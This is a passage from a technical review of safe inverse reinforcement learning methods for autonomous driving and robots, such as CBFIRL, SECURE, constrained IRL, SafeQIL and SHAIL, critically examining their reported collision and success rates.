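### Small improvements on a racecar and a drone

Yang, Chen and Gombolay tested CBFIRL on a simulated racecar in two dimensions and a drone in three. Each had to cross a map of moving obstacles to reach a target. Both tasks involve obstacle avoidance, but not lanes, right of way or drivers who might yield. The table gives the reported rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

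| Task | Collisions, AIRL | Collisions, CBFIRL | Success, AIRL | Success, CBFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racecar, 8 obstacles | 0.58 (0.07) | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.95 (0.03) |
| Racecar, 16 obstacles | 1.00 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.09) | 0.63 (0.28) | 0.64 (0.07) |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.19) | 0.34 (0.37) | 0.30 (0.33) |

Collisions fell by about 16%, 20% and 49% in relative terms, while success hardly changed. The largest reduction is among the least certain, because the drone's collision rate fell by 0.30 while AIRL's standard deviation was 0.40. With 8 obstacles, the rate fell by 0.09, about one standard deviation. The paper does not say what the standard deviations are taken over. If they are taken over, say, five training runs per method, only the result with 16 obstacles would be statistically convincing.

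The evaluation is also limited by its sample of 100 trajectories. At these rates, chance alone produces a difference of 0.09 or more between two policies with 100 drives each about one time in five.

Success and collision rates add up to more than one in both racecar settings, so a car that hits an obstacle on its way to the target can still count as a success. Collisions therefore did not always end the episode, and a crashed car could go on collecting reward. This may have led plain AIRL to learn a riskier policy than it would in a simulator that stops at impact.

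The reported collision rate, an average of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.12, is hard to interpret. If the rate were the share of episodes with a collision, it couldn't exceed one, so an average of 1.00 would require every run to score exactly 1.00 and the standard deviation would be zero. The rate may instead count several collisions within one episode.

However the results are interpreted, CBFIRL still crashed often. Yang, Chen and Gombolay attribute the remaining collisions to the balance between safety and reaching the target, and suggest adding a safety shield next.

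### SECURE: checking the action before the car takes it

The group built that shield in its next study, *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The method, SECURE, keeps the barrier loss but drops the derivative loss. It trains an ordinary AIRL policy and a separate barrier, and combines them only when the robot acts.

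At each step, the AIRL policy gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over actions. SECURE samples a batch of actions from this distribution, predicts the next state for each, and keeps those that satisfy the barrier's limit on how fast h may fall. If more than 10% of the batch passes, SECURE averages the passing actions and executes the average if it also satisfies the limit.

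The second check matters when an obstacle is straight ahead. Half of the safe actions may steer left and half right, so their average goes straight into the obstacle. In that case SECURE executes the safe action closest to the average.

If too few actions pass, SECURE widens the distribution and draws again, a step called adaptive resampling. It tries actions spread evenly over a set range and averages those that lead to states with negative h, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. It then increases the standard deviation along the direction of that average, without moving the mean. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, this also spreads the samples further in the opposite direction, away from danger, which provides the new safe actions.

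Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only braking is safe. Practically none of the sampled actions will brake. If each round adds 0.5 to the standard deviation, it reaches 1.6 after three rounds, and about 10.6% of the samples then brake. Their average is gentle braking at about 0.8 m/s². (The published formula divides by the number of all samples instead of the safe ones, which would shrink this to 0.08. That is probably a slip in the notation.)

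Widening the distribution can also produce actions that no real car could carry out. According to the paper's supplement, resampling always found enough safe actions in the simulations. If a simulator doesn't cap acceleration, a wide enough distribution will contain some action that stops any approach, but on a real road the tyres limit acceleration.

### Fewer crashes in the demolition derby

In the driving test, called the demolition derby, one car must cross from one corner of the map to the opposite one while 16 other cars move randomly. The figures are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. In this task, "dangerous" means that a collision occurred.

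| Method | Reached the goal | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 17.9% | 65.7% |
| AIRL | 46.8% | 75.4% |
| SECURE | 49.2% | 4.2% |

The dangerous rate fell by 71 percentage points, and no standard deviation in the table exceeds 5.6 points, so noise can't explain the difference. The success rates understate the benefit, because AIRL's successes again include cars that hit something. If the dangerous rate counts episodes, at most 24.6% of AIRL's drives reached the goal without a collision, compared with at least 45% of SECURE's.

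About half of SECURE's drives still ended without reaching the goal, though nearly all of those avoided a collision. The shield made failures safer but did not reduce how often they happened. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a tall block, toppling the block ruins the task, so the shield improved both safety and success. It cut topples from 31.3% to zero and raised the success rate from 52.9% to 96.6%.

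Most of the safety in the derby came from resampling. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried a version that kept drawing actions from the original distribution and took a random action after a fixed number of attempts. SECURE's advantage over this version was 68.2%, apparently in percentage points, which would put the version near AIRL's level. The AIRL policy evidently gave unsafe actions so much of the probability that drawing from it again rarely produced a safe one.

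The direction of widening hardly mattered in this task, where widening equally in all directions gave a dangerous rate of 6.4%, according to the supplement. Direction mattered a great deal in the pushing task, where equal widening toppled the block in 54.2% of episodes. The proposed explanation is that an odd but safe action, such as pulling the arm back, can lead to states that neither the policy nor the barrier encountered in training.

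### How good is the learned barrier?

Yang, Chen and colleagues also trained a barrier for a simple simulated robot whose true barrier is known. They used the true function to label 800 safe and 800 unsafe states, and compared the learned barrier with the true one on a grid of nine million states. The learned barrier marked 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe and 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe.

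This shows that a network can learn a good barrier from a few correctly labelled examples. The true barrier in this test depends on the robot's velocity as well as its distance from the obstacle. In the derby, as in CBFIRL, a program chose the near-danger states by distance alone, and the barrier was much cruder, marking 39% of the safe test states as unsafe. This may be one reason so many drives did not reach the goal, although plain AIRL did no better.

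Near-danger examples are scarce in real driving, so the supplement's tests with less data matter. With one near-danger state for every two safe ones, the collision rate in the derby was 5.0%. With one for every four, it rose to 73.7%, because the barrier marked every unsafe test state as safe. (The supplement's explanation is that h was positive for all states, which contradicts its own figure of 37.7% of safe states wrongly marked unsafe.) Yet a balanced set of about ten states of each kind gave a rate of only 14.0%. The increase therefore came from the imbalance rather than the shortage of data, and a designer could avoid much of it by discarding safe states or giving them less weight.

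Flipping half of the safe and unsafe labels should leave almost no information about danger in a balanced set, but the derby's collision rate rose only from 3.3% to 5.3%. Yang, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that SECURE is robust to noisy labels. But some of the improvement could come from something other than what the barrier learned about danger, such as the way averaging and widening change the driving. Running the same procedure with an untrained barrier would help settle this.

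The paper acknowledges that collecting near-danger states may not be feasible in real driving, where it could put people at risk. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead infers constraints from the expert's behaviour and uses them to produce the labels.

Vishwakarma and colleagues recover a reward that is itself a barrier. They need no danger labels because they treat the expert's states as safe and the learner's own states as unsafe. In a simulated maze, this reduced collisions from 20.5% to zero for GAIL and from 12.3% to zero for MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model instead of training a policy network. Plain AIRL already had no collisions. The walls did not move during a drive, so this test was easier than the derby.

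They also ran 20 trials per method on a one-tenth-scale car. Collisions fell from 10 to none for GAIL and from 6 to none for MPAIL. But the GAIL version reached the goal only once, so its lack of collisions is little evidence of useful driving. The MPAIL version reached the goal 13 times. Even with no collisions in 20 trials, the true collision rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

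Although the method is described as using "no labels", it gets some information about danger from one of the reward's inputs, which indicates whether an obstacle occupies the spot beneath the robot. The method also treats the learner's states as unsafe, which becomes less accurate as the learner improves. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier can become too conservative when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to do the task. In the maze, adding the barrier reduced MPAIL's average task reward from 0.455 to 0.338.

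### A penalty in training or a shield in use

A further derby experiment in the supplement provides the closest comparison between CBFIRL's approach and SECURE's. The barrier and the policy were trained jointly, with no shield. The collision rate was 77.7%, against 72.3% for plain AIRL and 3.3% for SECURE. The success rate also fell, to 32.3%. Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of weighting imitation against safety and to the barrier changing while the policy was learning. CBFIRL avoids the second problem by training its barrier first, so the experiment is an imperfect test of CBFIRL's approach.

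In another experiment, a variant of SECURE followed the slope of the learned h to look for the nearest safe action whenever the policy proposed an unsafe one. It collided in 81.0% of episodes and reached the goal in 7.7%. The suggested reason is that the search got stuck at local peaks of h. CBFIRL probably shares this weakness, because its derivative loss also adjusts actions by following the slope of a learned h. The standard version of SECURE instead samples many actions and checks the value of h that each would lead to.

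A penalty can do much more with a better barrier. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), a different group, trained a simulated agent to cross a flat world with obstacles. The task involved no road traffic, and they used ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written barrier and no inferred reward. They put the penalty in the reward and also tried a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one the barrier allows. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal in 1,000 random test worlds.

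| Safety measure in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The penalty alone brought most of the improvement, but about one run in twelve still failed. The filter did better while it was on. With it off, an agent that had trained behind the filter did worse than one with no safety measure at all, because it had never experienced the consequences of its unsafe actions. Adding the penalty during training removed most of this dependence. With the filter off, the combined method did slightly better than the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widened when random disturbances affected the agent's movement, with the combined method reaching 91.7% and the penalty alone 87.6%.

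For a car, the choice depends partly on what model and computing time are available while driving. A penalty requires a model of the vehicle and its surroundings only during training, and adds no computation afterwards. SECURE needs its model and its barrier at every step, so it also has to predict how the surrounding cars will move. In the derby it took 0.061 seconds per action on average on a desktop processor, with a standard deviation of 0.162 seconds, so some decisions took far longer. A decision one standard deviation above the average would take about 0.22 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels almost 7 metres.

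A shield corrects unsafe actions where the penalised policy has learned the wrong response, but it leaves the underlying policy as dangerous as before. If the barrier fails, as it did with unbalanced data, SECURE drives about as badly as plain AIRL.

Unlike *CBF-RL*, neither CBFIRL nor SECURE combines a penalty with a filter during training. Doing so in AIRL would leave f unconstrained in crash states throughout training, because a working filter keeps the learner from ever crashing. SECURE avoids this by training AIRL without the shield. Its discriminator trains on the learner's crashes, so the recovered reward may reflect them.

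## Constrained IRL: keeping safety limits separate from the reward

CBFIRL and SECURE infer an ordinary AIRL reward and then correct the driving. Constrained IRL instead applies the safety limits while it infers the reward. The reward then describes what the driver prefers among the safe options, and the limits stay in a separate function that an engineer can inspect, tighten or reuse on another road. The designer may supply the limits, or the algorithm may infer them from the expert's driving.

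### Adding limits to the decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost c(s,a) for each action in each state, and a limit ε on the total cost. The policy has to maximise its expected discounted reward while keeping

E[c(s₀,a₀) + γ·c(s₁,a₁) + γ²·c(s₂,a₂) + …] ≤ ε.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls the constraint hard if ε is the lowest cost a drive can have, usually zero, and soft if ε is higher. If a collision has a cost of 1 and we ignore discounting, ε = 0.01 allows the policy to crash in one drive out of a hundred, while ε = 0 allows no crashes.

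Fischer, Eyberg and colleagues, in *Sampling-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Safety Constraints*, apply a hard constraint to every single action. In state s, the car may choose only from the set

A(s) = {a : c_k(s,a) ≤ 0 for every k},

where each c_k expresses one safety rule. Every state must leave at least one permitted action. The group, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW, argues that a reward cannot adequately weigh energy consumption against a human life. With a collision penalty, the level of safety depends on the size of the penalty.

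The simplest way to respect such limits is to train a policy without them and use a filter to block unsafe actions during driving. Fischer and colleagues reject this because the value learned for each action is then based on what could follow it without limits. For example, a car might get 6 points for staying in its lane, or 10 for pulling in behind a lorry and overtaking at the next step. If the overtaking lane is never free at that point, the car gets stuck behind the lorry and earns only 2. A policy trained without limits still pulls in behind the lorry, because the 10 points include a manoeuvre that the filter will block.

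Their method, constrained soft reinforcement learning, uses the limits during training as well:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), with the sum over the actions in A(s).

The policy picks each permitted action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α) and never picks any other. "Soft" refers to the entropy bonus, which α scales. Ordinary soft reinforcement learning uses the same formulas but sums over all actions. Restricting the sum to permitted actions corrects the error in the lorry example, because the value of pulling in no longer includes the impossible overtaking move.

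The formula for V also gives higher values to states that leave several actions open. With α = 0.1, three equally good actions add 0.1 · ln 3 = 0.11 points to a state's value, while a single action adds nothing. In the Karlsruhe simulations, a higher α therefore led to fewer lane changes. The cars tended to stay in the centre lane behind another vehicle, where fewer constraints applied than while overtaking.

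### What a hidden constraint does to the reward

An invented example shows why the limits matter for the reward itself. An expert changes lane in 20% of the recorded cases. In half of all cases another car blocks the gap, but the model has no input for this. A maximum entropy fit that ignores the constraint explains the 20% entirely by preference. The reward for changing lane, relative to staying, is then

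ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

A constrained fit leaves out the blocked cases, in which staying was the only option. All the lane changes fall in the other half, so the driver took 40% of the real opportunities:

ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

About 70% of the driver's apparent dislike of lane changes came from the other cars.

The two rewards give different predictions on a quieter road, where other cars block the gap only 10% of the time. The same expert would change lane in 0.9 · 40% = 36% of cases. The constrained reward gives this figure, but the unconstrained one still gives 20%.

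The unconstrained policy is also dangerous on the original road. It changes lane in 20% of cases whether or not the gap is free, so half of its lane changes go into an occupied gap. Adding a filter afterwards stops these, but the car then changes lane in only 10% of cases, half as often as the expert.

However, the constrained reward is even more dangerous without its constraint. In the blocked cases, the lane change has probability zero whatever its reward, so those cases do not affect the learned reward. A planner given only the value −0.41 would move into occupied gaps 40% of the time, so anyone who reuses the reward needs the constraint too.

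If the model had an input for the blocked gap, ordinary IRL could learn a strong penalty for it. With the constraint, the algorithm doesn't have to infer from data what the designer already knows.

### Matching the expert under constraints

Fischer and colleagues keep the maximum entropy IRL rule that the learner's average features should match the expert's, but they compute the normalising constant Z by summing only over permitted trajectories, and they apply the expert's constraints to the learner. Blocked gaps then prevent lane changes for the learner as much as for the expert, so any remaining difference in lane changes comes from the reward.

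They tested it in the traffic simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). The car drives on a circular three-lane highway, 1,000 metres long, and decides at each step whether to keep its lane or move left or right. There are 30 to 60 other cars in training and up to 90 in the tests. A rule-based module determines which lane changes are safe. Separate controllers handle steering and following distance, so keeping the lane is always permitted. The expert is a simulated agent whose reward at each step is its speed divided by 24 m/s, minus 1 if it changes lanes. The learners received 20,000 of its drives, each five steps long.

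To compute the learner's average features, the algorithm needs new drives after each change to the reward. Guided cost learning (GCL) and relative entropy IRL save some of this work by importance sampling, in which the algorithm takes drives from another policy and reweights them. GCL weights a drive τ by

w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / π_sample(τ),

where π_sample(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces the drive. Drives with a high reward count for more, and so do drives that the sampling policy rarely produces, to make up for their rarity.

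Under constraints, the reward and the probability of a drive change the weight in the same direction. On an open road, the reward is high because the car is fast, and each particular drive is improbable because the car has many permitted actions. In a traffic jam, the reward is low because the car is slow, and each drive is probable because the car often has only one permitted action.

Suppose half the drives take place on an open road, with a reward of 1 and two equally likely courses of action. The other half take place in a jam, with a reward of 0.3 and only one possible course of action. The weights are e¹/0.5 = 5.44 for the open road and e^0.3/1 = 1.35 for the jam. If speed is the only feature and equals the reward, the true average speed is 0.65, but the weighted average is 0.86. The weights favour the open road as if the driver had chosen it, although traffic decides whether the road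 is open. Training stops when the weighted average equals the expert's average, so the learner ends up driving more slowly than the expert.

Fischer and colleagues measured this bias under ideal conditions, using drives from the expert's own policy and the true reward. The expert's average speed feature was 0.72, and it changed lane in 6.9% of steps. Applying GCL's weights to the same drives gave estimates of 0.89 and 18%. The table shows how the trained policies drove, averaged over all traffic densities.

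| Method | Average speed | Steps with a lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15.29 m/s | 5.7% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, no importance sampling | 15.34 m/s | 5.9% |
| Relative entropy IRL | 15.52 m/s | 11.0% |
| GCL | 14.70 m/s | 4.0% |

As predicted, GCL's weights overstated both features, and its policy drove more slowly and changed lanes less often than the expert. The relative entropy IRL policy changed lanes nearly twice as often as the expert. Only the version without importance sampling came close to the expert on both measures.

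The test favoured constrained IRL, because the expert optimised a reward of the form the learner was fitting and obeyed the same safety module. Human drivers follow limits that no module contains. The results also don't measure how many collisions the method prevents. Fischer and colleagues note that there were no safety violations "by design", since the module removed every unsafe lane change. That guarantee holds only if the module's rules are adequate and keeping the lane is always safe, but a sudden cut-in can make keeping the lane unsafe.

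### Inferring limits that nobody wrote down

Some limits, such as the safe gap in the survey's highway-merging example, are hard to write as rules. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers such limits from demonstrations. It usually assumes that the reward is known and searches for the constraint that explains why the expert did not get a higher reward.

The algorithm first trains a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraint, which initially forbids nothing. It then compares the policy's drives with the experts' and raises the cost of behaviour that appears only in the policy's drives. In the merging example, with a reward for saving time, the policy might begin by cutting into a 10-metre gap at 30 m/s. No expert does this, so its cost rises, and the next policy has to wait for a longer gap. In slow traffic the experts accept 10-metre gaps, so the cost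 there stays low. The two steps repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

The survey uses a route-planning example to explain why a constraint might transfer better than a penalty. The shortest route is worth 10 points but passes through a place that the expert avoids by taking a route worth 9. A penalty of 1.5 explains this choice because it lowers the shortest route to 8.5. If the safe route is worth only 8 in a new environment, the penalty is too small and the learner goes through the forbidden place, whereas a constraint would still rule it out. However, constraints are also rigid, so a rule against crossing a solid line would still apply when crossing it is the only way to avoid a pedestrian.

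*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task used in most driving tests of ICRL. The task is built from HighD, a set of recordings of German highway traffic. One car has to reach the end of the road among the recorded vehicles. In one version it may not exceed 40 m/s, and in the other it must stay at least 20 metres from other cars. Nobody knows the exact limits human drivers obey, so Liu and colleagues trained artificial experts to obey known ones. They define the violation rate as the probability that a policy breaks the constraint during a drive.

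*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same two scenarios. The 2024 method lets the designer choose how confident to be that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. At 70% confidence, the paper reported a lower violation rate and more reward than the other methods.

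These tests involve driving, but their limits are much simpler than the one in the merging example. At 40 m/s, a car covers 20 metres in half a second, so a policy could tailgate at high speed and still have a violation rate of zero.

### SafeQIL: a reward for staying near the demonstrations

A constraint on whole drives can be very strict. Some ICRL methods multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, so one doubtful step can make a drive of several hundred steps count as unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) avoids this with SafeQIL, a method that scores each step separately and does not infer a constraint.

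A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state came from the demonstrations. The safety reward is log φ(s), which is near zero in familiar states and strongly negative in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL mixes it with the known task reward r:

R = φ(s) · r + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s).

With a task reward of 1, a state with φ = 0.9 gives 0.89 and a state with φ = 0.1 gives −1.97. An agent that leaves familiar states can improve its score by returning to them, which a ban on the whole drive would not encourage.

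SafeQIL also limits the value of unfamiliar states. It finds the closest demonstrated state and penalises the critic if it gives the unfamiliar state a higher value. (The published formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one, probably by mistake.) Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar states cannot have higher values than demonstrated ones if the safety assessment is a strict yes or no. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the probabilities that the algorithm actually uses.

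They tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Two of the tasks use a car-like robot, but none involves a road or traffic. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations that a person recorded with a keyboard. The table gives the average total cost of safety violations per episode, which is not a violation rate, with the task reward in brackets. VICRL is Liu and colleagues' own ICRL method, which estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety.

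| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | GAIL with SAC | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 44.8 (7.2) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.0 (11.9) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons, car robot | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 98.2 (0.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box, car robot | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 88.0 (0.8) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

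SafeQIL had a lower cost than both SAC and GAIL on every task. VICRL was safer on three tasks, but on both car tasks it lost far more reward. On the goal task, VICRL had a higher cost than the algorithm that ignores safety.

All of these results look poor next to the human column. The person broke no constraints and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so safety did not require SafeQIL's low rewards there. Some of the averages are also very uncertain, because each method had only three training runs. SafeQIL's cost on the button task has a standard deviation of 73, slightly more than its average.

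Removing the safety reward raised the cost on the goal task from 34.2 to 45.0, close to SAC's 49.2, so the discriminator contributes something. But the methods generally did worse with more demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the demonstrator's strategy changed between recording sessions, leaving conflicting actions for similar states. Traffic recordings come from thousands of drivers, so this problem would probably be worse in driving data.

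### A barrier trained on inferred constraints

An inferred constraint can also supply the danger labels that CBFIRL and SECURE took from a distance threshold. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* starts with a reference controller, a program that steers toward the goal without accounting for safety. The method also requires a model of the system's dynamics and an expert who acts as the controller would except where safety prevents it.

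The program repeatedly runs the controller under the current constraint and trains a network to output 1 for the states it visits and −1 for the expert's. The loss is squared error, so the best output for a state is (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the number of visits by the controller and q is the number by the expert. A state counts as unsafe if the output reaches a threshold, which was between 0.3 and 0.6 in the experiments. At 0.6, at least 80% of the visits to an unsafe state were the controller's. Once the constraint has settled, the program runs the controller from random starting points, labels the states it reaches and trains the barrier on those labels. In use, the barrier filters the controller's output by selecting the safe action closest to the controller's choice.

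These labels could be better than distance-based ones. The paper builds on an earlier proof that an ideal version of constraint inference also marks the states from which a collision has become unavoidable. Those would include the fast approaches that CBFIRL's distance threshold missed.

The experiments covered four simple systems. The Dubins car, a standard model that moves at constant speed and can only steer, is the closest of these to driving. It had to get around one square obstacle, with no other vehicles. The table gives collision rates, with success rates in brackets. For the pendulum, a collision means leaving a fixed range of positions and speeds. ROCBF is an earlier method that learns from demonstrations alone and treats the edge of the region the expert visited as unsafe.

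| System | Inferred constraint | ROCBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% (80.6%) | 0% (9.8%) | 0% (86.2%) |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% (99.8%) | 5.0% (95.0%) | 0.6% (99.4%) |
| Dubins car | 1.8% (97.6%) | 69.3% (6.4%) | 0.3% (99.6%) |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% (77.2%) | 75.0% (0%) | 1.5% (98.0%) |

The last column shows how much worse the results are when the labels are inferred. The difference is small for the Dubins car. For the quadrotor, which has six state variables, inferred labels led to about eleven times as many collisions as true ones. Part of this increase came from a shortcut that trains the barrier only once, at the end. Retraining it in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3%.

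The comparison with ROCBF is somewhat uneven, because the new method has a reference controller that shows where the expert would have gone without the danger. For a car, the reference controller might be a route planner that ignores other traffic, but human drivers would deviate from its choices for many reasons besides safety.

### "Never demonstrated" is not "unsafe"

All of these methods treat a state's absence from the demonstrations as some evidence of danger. Liu and colleagues say directly that if no expert ever visits a place, it is reasonable to conclude that the place is unsafe. This inference often works for a robot surrounded by hidden obstacles, but drivers stay out of many states because they have nothing to gain there or because the situation never came up.

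The mistake appears clearly in the experiments. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) applied three methods to the HighD recordings, and all three learned to require more distance at higher speeds, with a time gap of about 3 to 4.5 seconds. But two of them also assigned a high cost to very large gaps, as if being far from other cars were dangerous. The paper's own method avoided this, possibly because its correction step ensures a low cost for the expert's trajectories. Similarly, the network that supplied labels for the point robot's barrier marked distant empty space as forbidden, because the expert's routes all passed near the obstacle.

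The survey calls a ban on every unvisited state a "trivial solution", since it fits any demonstrations perfectly. Its remedy is to look for the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour. In the maximum entropy model, a shortcut with a reward of 10 is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to be taken as a detour with a reward of 5. If experts take neither, the absence of the shortcut is much stronger evidence of a constraint, so the algorithm forbids the shortcut first and may never need to forbid the detour.

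Other researchers accept the pessimism. One method in the survey permits only behaviour whose average features are a mixture of the experts' own. It doesn't require a known reward, but it can perform badly on new tasks. SafeQIL penalises unfamiliar states without forbidding them, and Papadopoulos and Vouros concede that this can still make the agent too cautious or too bold where demonstrations are sparse. According to the barrier paper, the barrier constraint also becomes too strict if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety.

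Zhang, Chou and Chiu give the most direct reply in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026). They count unvisited behaviour as evidence of a limit only if it would have earned the expert more reward. For example, a driver who cares only about speed but holds 25 m/s behind a lorry would earn more by going faster, so if the driver is choosing well, some limit must apply at exactly that point. The same driver never parks on the hard shoulder, but parking there would earn less, so not doing it isn't evidence of a limit.

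The method finds such cases by learning a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and generating small variations of them that would earn more reward. It treats these variations as violations without carrying them out. Zhang and colleagues used only safe data and report safer policies than earlier offline methods produced in simulated robot control.

This reply is convincing only if the assumed reward is right. The driver behind the lorry may want a relaxed journey, in which case the method would infer a limit where there is only a preference. Likewise, in the blocked-lane example, a reward of −1.39 with no constraint and a reward of −0.41 with half the gaps blocked both predict lane changes in 20% of cases, so we can't tell from the lane-change rate which is true. ICRL also usually assumes a known reward, which is awkward for driving because engineers turned to IRL when they could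 not write one.

Demonstrations from drivers with different preferences might help to separate safety limits from the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups and infers a separate reward for each group, along with a constraint that all groups share. It gives the example of a city where aggressive and cautious drivers obey the same speed limits and lane boundaries. If both kinds of driver stop at the same point, a shared constraint is a better explanation than a preference they happen to have in common.

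The opposite mistake is to treat whatever was demonstrated as safe, and it may matter more on real roads. The barrier paper mentions tailgating as a danger that is hard to define but an expert avoids. Ordinary drivers often tailgate, and because any one instance rarely ends in a crash, recordings of normal traffic will contain plenty of it. A constraint that fits those recordings permits tailgating, and SafeQIL's discriminator would rate it as familiar and therefore safe.

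## SHAIL, DriveIRL and fail-safe imitation: filtering unsafe manoeuvres

Before the car carries out a manoeuvre, a safety filter predicts where the surrounding vehicles will be and removes the manoeuvre if it would lead to a collision. Unlike a constraint inferred from recordings, the filter doesn't depend on what drivers usually do. SECURE makes this check with a learned barrier. SHAIL, DriveIRL and fail-safe adversarial imitation use simple physical rules instead, so their filters need no examples of danger. How well these rule-based filters work depends largely on what the rules assume about other drivers.

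### SHAIL: a menu of manoeuvres

Jamgochian and colleagues' safety-aware hierarchical adversarial imitation learning (SHAIL) splits driving into two levels. A learned policy picks a manoeuvre from a fixed set, and a simple controller carries it out. Each manoeuvre is a target speed and a time in which to reach it. If the car is travelling at 5 m/s and the policy picks "8 m/s in 2 seconds", the controller accelerates the car at a constant 1.5 m/s².

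The recordings contain accelerations but no labels for the manoeuvre each driver intended. SHAIL doesn't need such labels because it keeps GAIL's discriminator, which rates the state and acceleration at each time step. The reward for a manoeuvre is the discounted sum of these ratings over its duration.

Safety enters when the policy chooses. Let ψ(o|s) be the learned preference for manoeuvre o in state s, and p_safe(o|s) the predicted probability that the manoeuvre is safe. The car then picks manoeuvres with probability

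π(o|s) = p_safe(o|s)·ψ(o|s) / Σ p_safe(o′|s)·ψ(o′|s),

where the sum runs over the whole menu.

Suppose the preferences are 0.6 for accelerating, 0.3 for holding speed and 0.1 for braking hard, and the filter classifies accelerating as unsafe. The products are 0, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 0.4, gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Holding speed is still three times as likely as braking hard. If the filter instead gave accelerating a 50% chance of being safe, the probabilities would be 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14.

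The same prediction can end a manoeuvre early. If a gap closes while the car is accelerating into it, the car abandons the manoeuvre and the policy chooses again.

### Fewer collisions at a roundabout, with jerkier driving

Jamgochian and colleagues tested SHAIL at an American roundabout where the INTERACTION recordings cover more than 750 vehicles. They believed it was the most difficult roundabout in the set. The simulator keeps the controlled car on its recorded path, so the policy sets only the car's speed. The other cars follow their recorded movements, but in the tests they brake if they are about to hit the controlled car and it is not at fault.

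In this experiment the filter was binary. It rejected a manoeuvre if the car would hit another vehicle, assuming that vehicle kept its current velocity. It always allowed the hardest braking manoeuvre, so that the car had at least one option.

The table gives the share of episodes without a collision. In the first test, the models trained and drove on the same recording. In the second, they trained on four recordings and drove on a fifth. Acceleration divergence, measured in the first test, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's accelerations and the human drivers'. The figures for the learned models are averages over five training runs.

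| Model | Collision-free, same recording | Collision-free, unseen recording | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 66.2% | 56.3% | 0.050 |
| Behaviour cloning | 45.3% | 40.4% | 0.275 |
| GAIL | 68.3% | 51.6% | 0.016 |
| SHAIL without the safety layer | 53.0% | 39.9% | 0.333 |
| SHAIL | 77.7% | 64.4% | 0.312 |

SHAIL beat GAIL by 9.4 percentage points on the familiar recording and by 12.8 on the unseen one, both well beyond the variation between runs. Without its safety layer, SHAIL, which chooses among manoeuvres, did worse than GAIL, which can change its acceleration at every step. That version also lacked early termination, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting manoeuvres and how much from stopping them partway.

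SHAIL's accelerations were much less human than GAIL's, with a divergence of 0.312 against 0.016. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this to their overly simple menu, since holding one acceleration after another makes the driving jerky. The divergence was just as large without the safety layer, which supports their explanation. On the unseen recording, SHAIL's cars were also further from the real cars' positions after ten seconds, with a root mean squared error of 18.1 metres against GAIL's 14.7.

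### Why the filtered car still crashes

SHAIL crashed in 22.3% of episodes on the familiar recording and 35.6% on the unseen one. The paper concludes that the safety layer makes it possible to guarantee that the car executes only safe and feasible actions. But that guarantee requires an accurate predictor, and a constant-velocity forecast is poorly suited to a roundabout.

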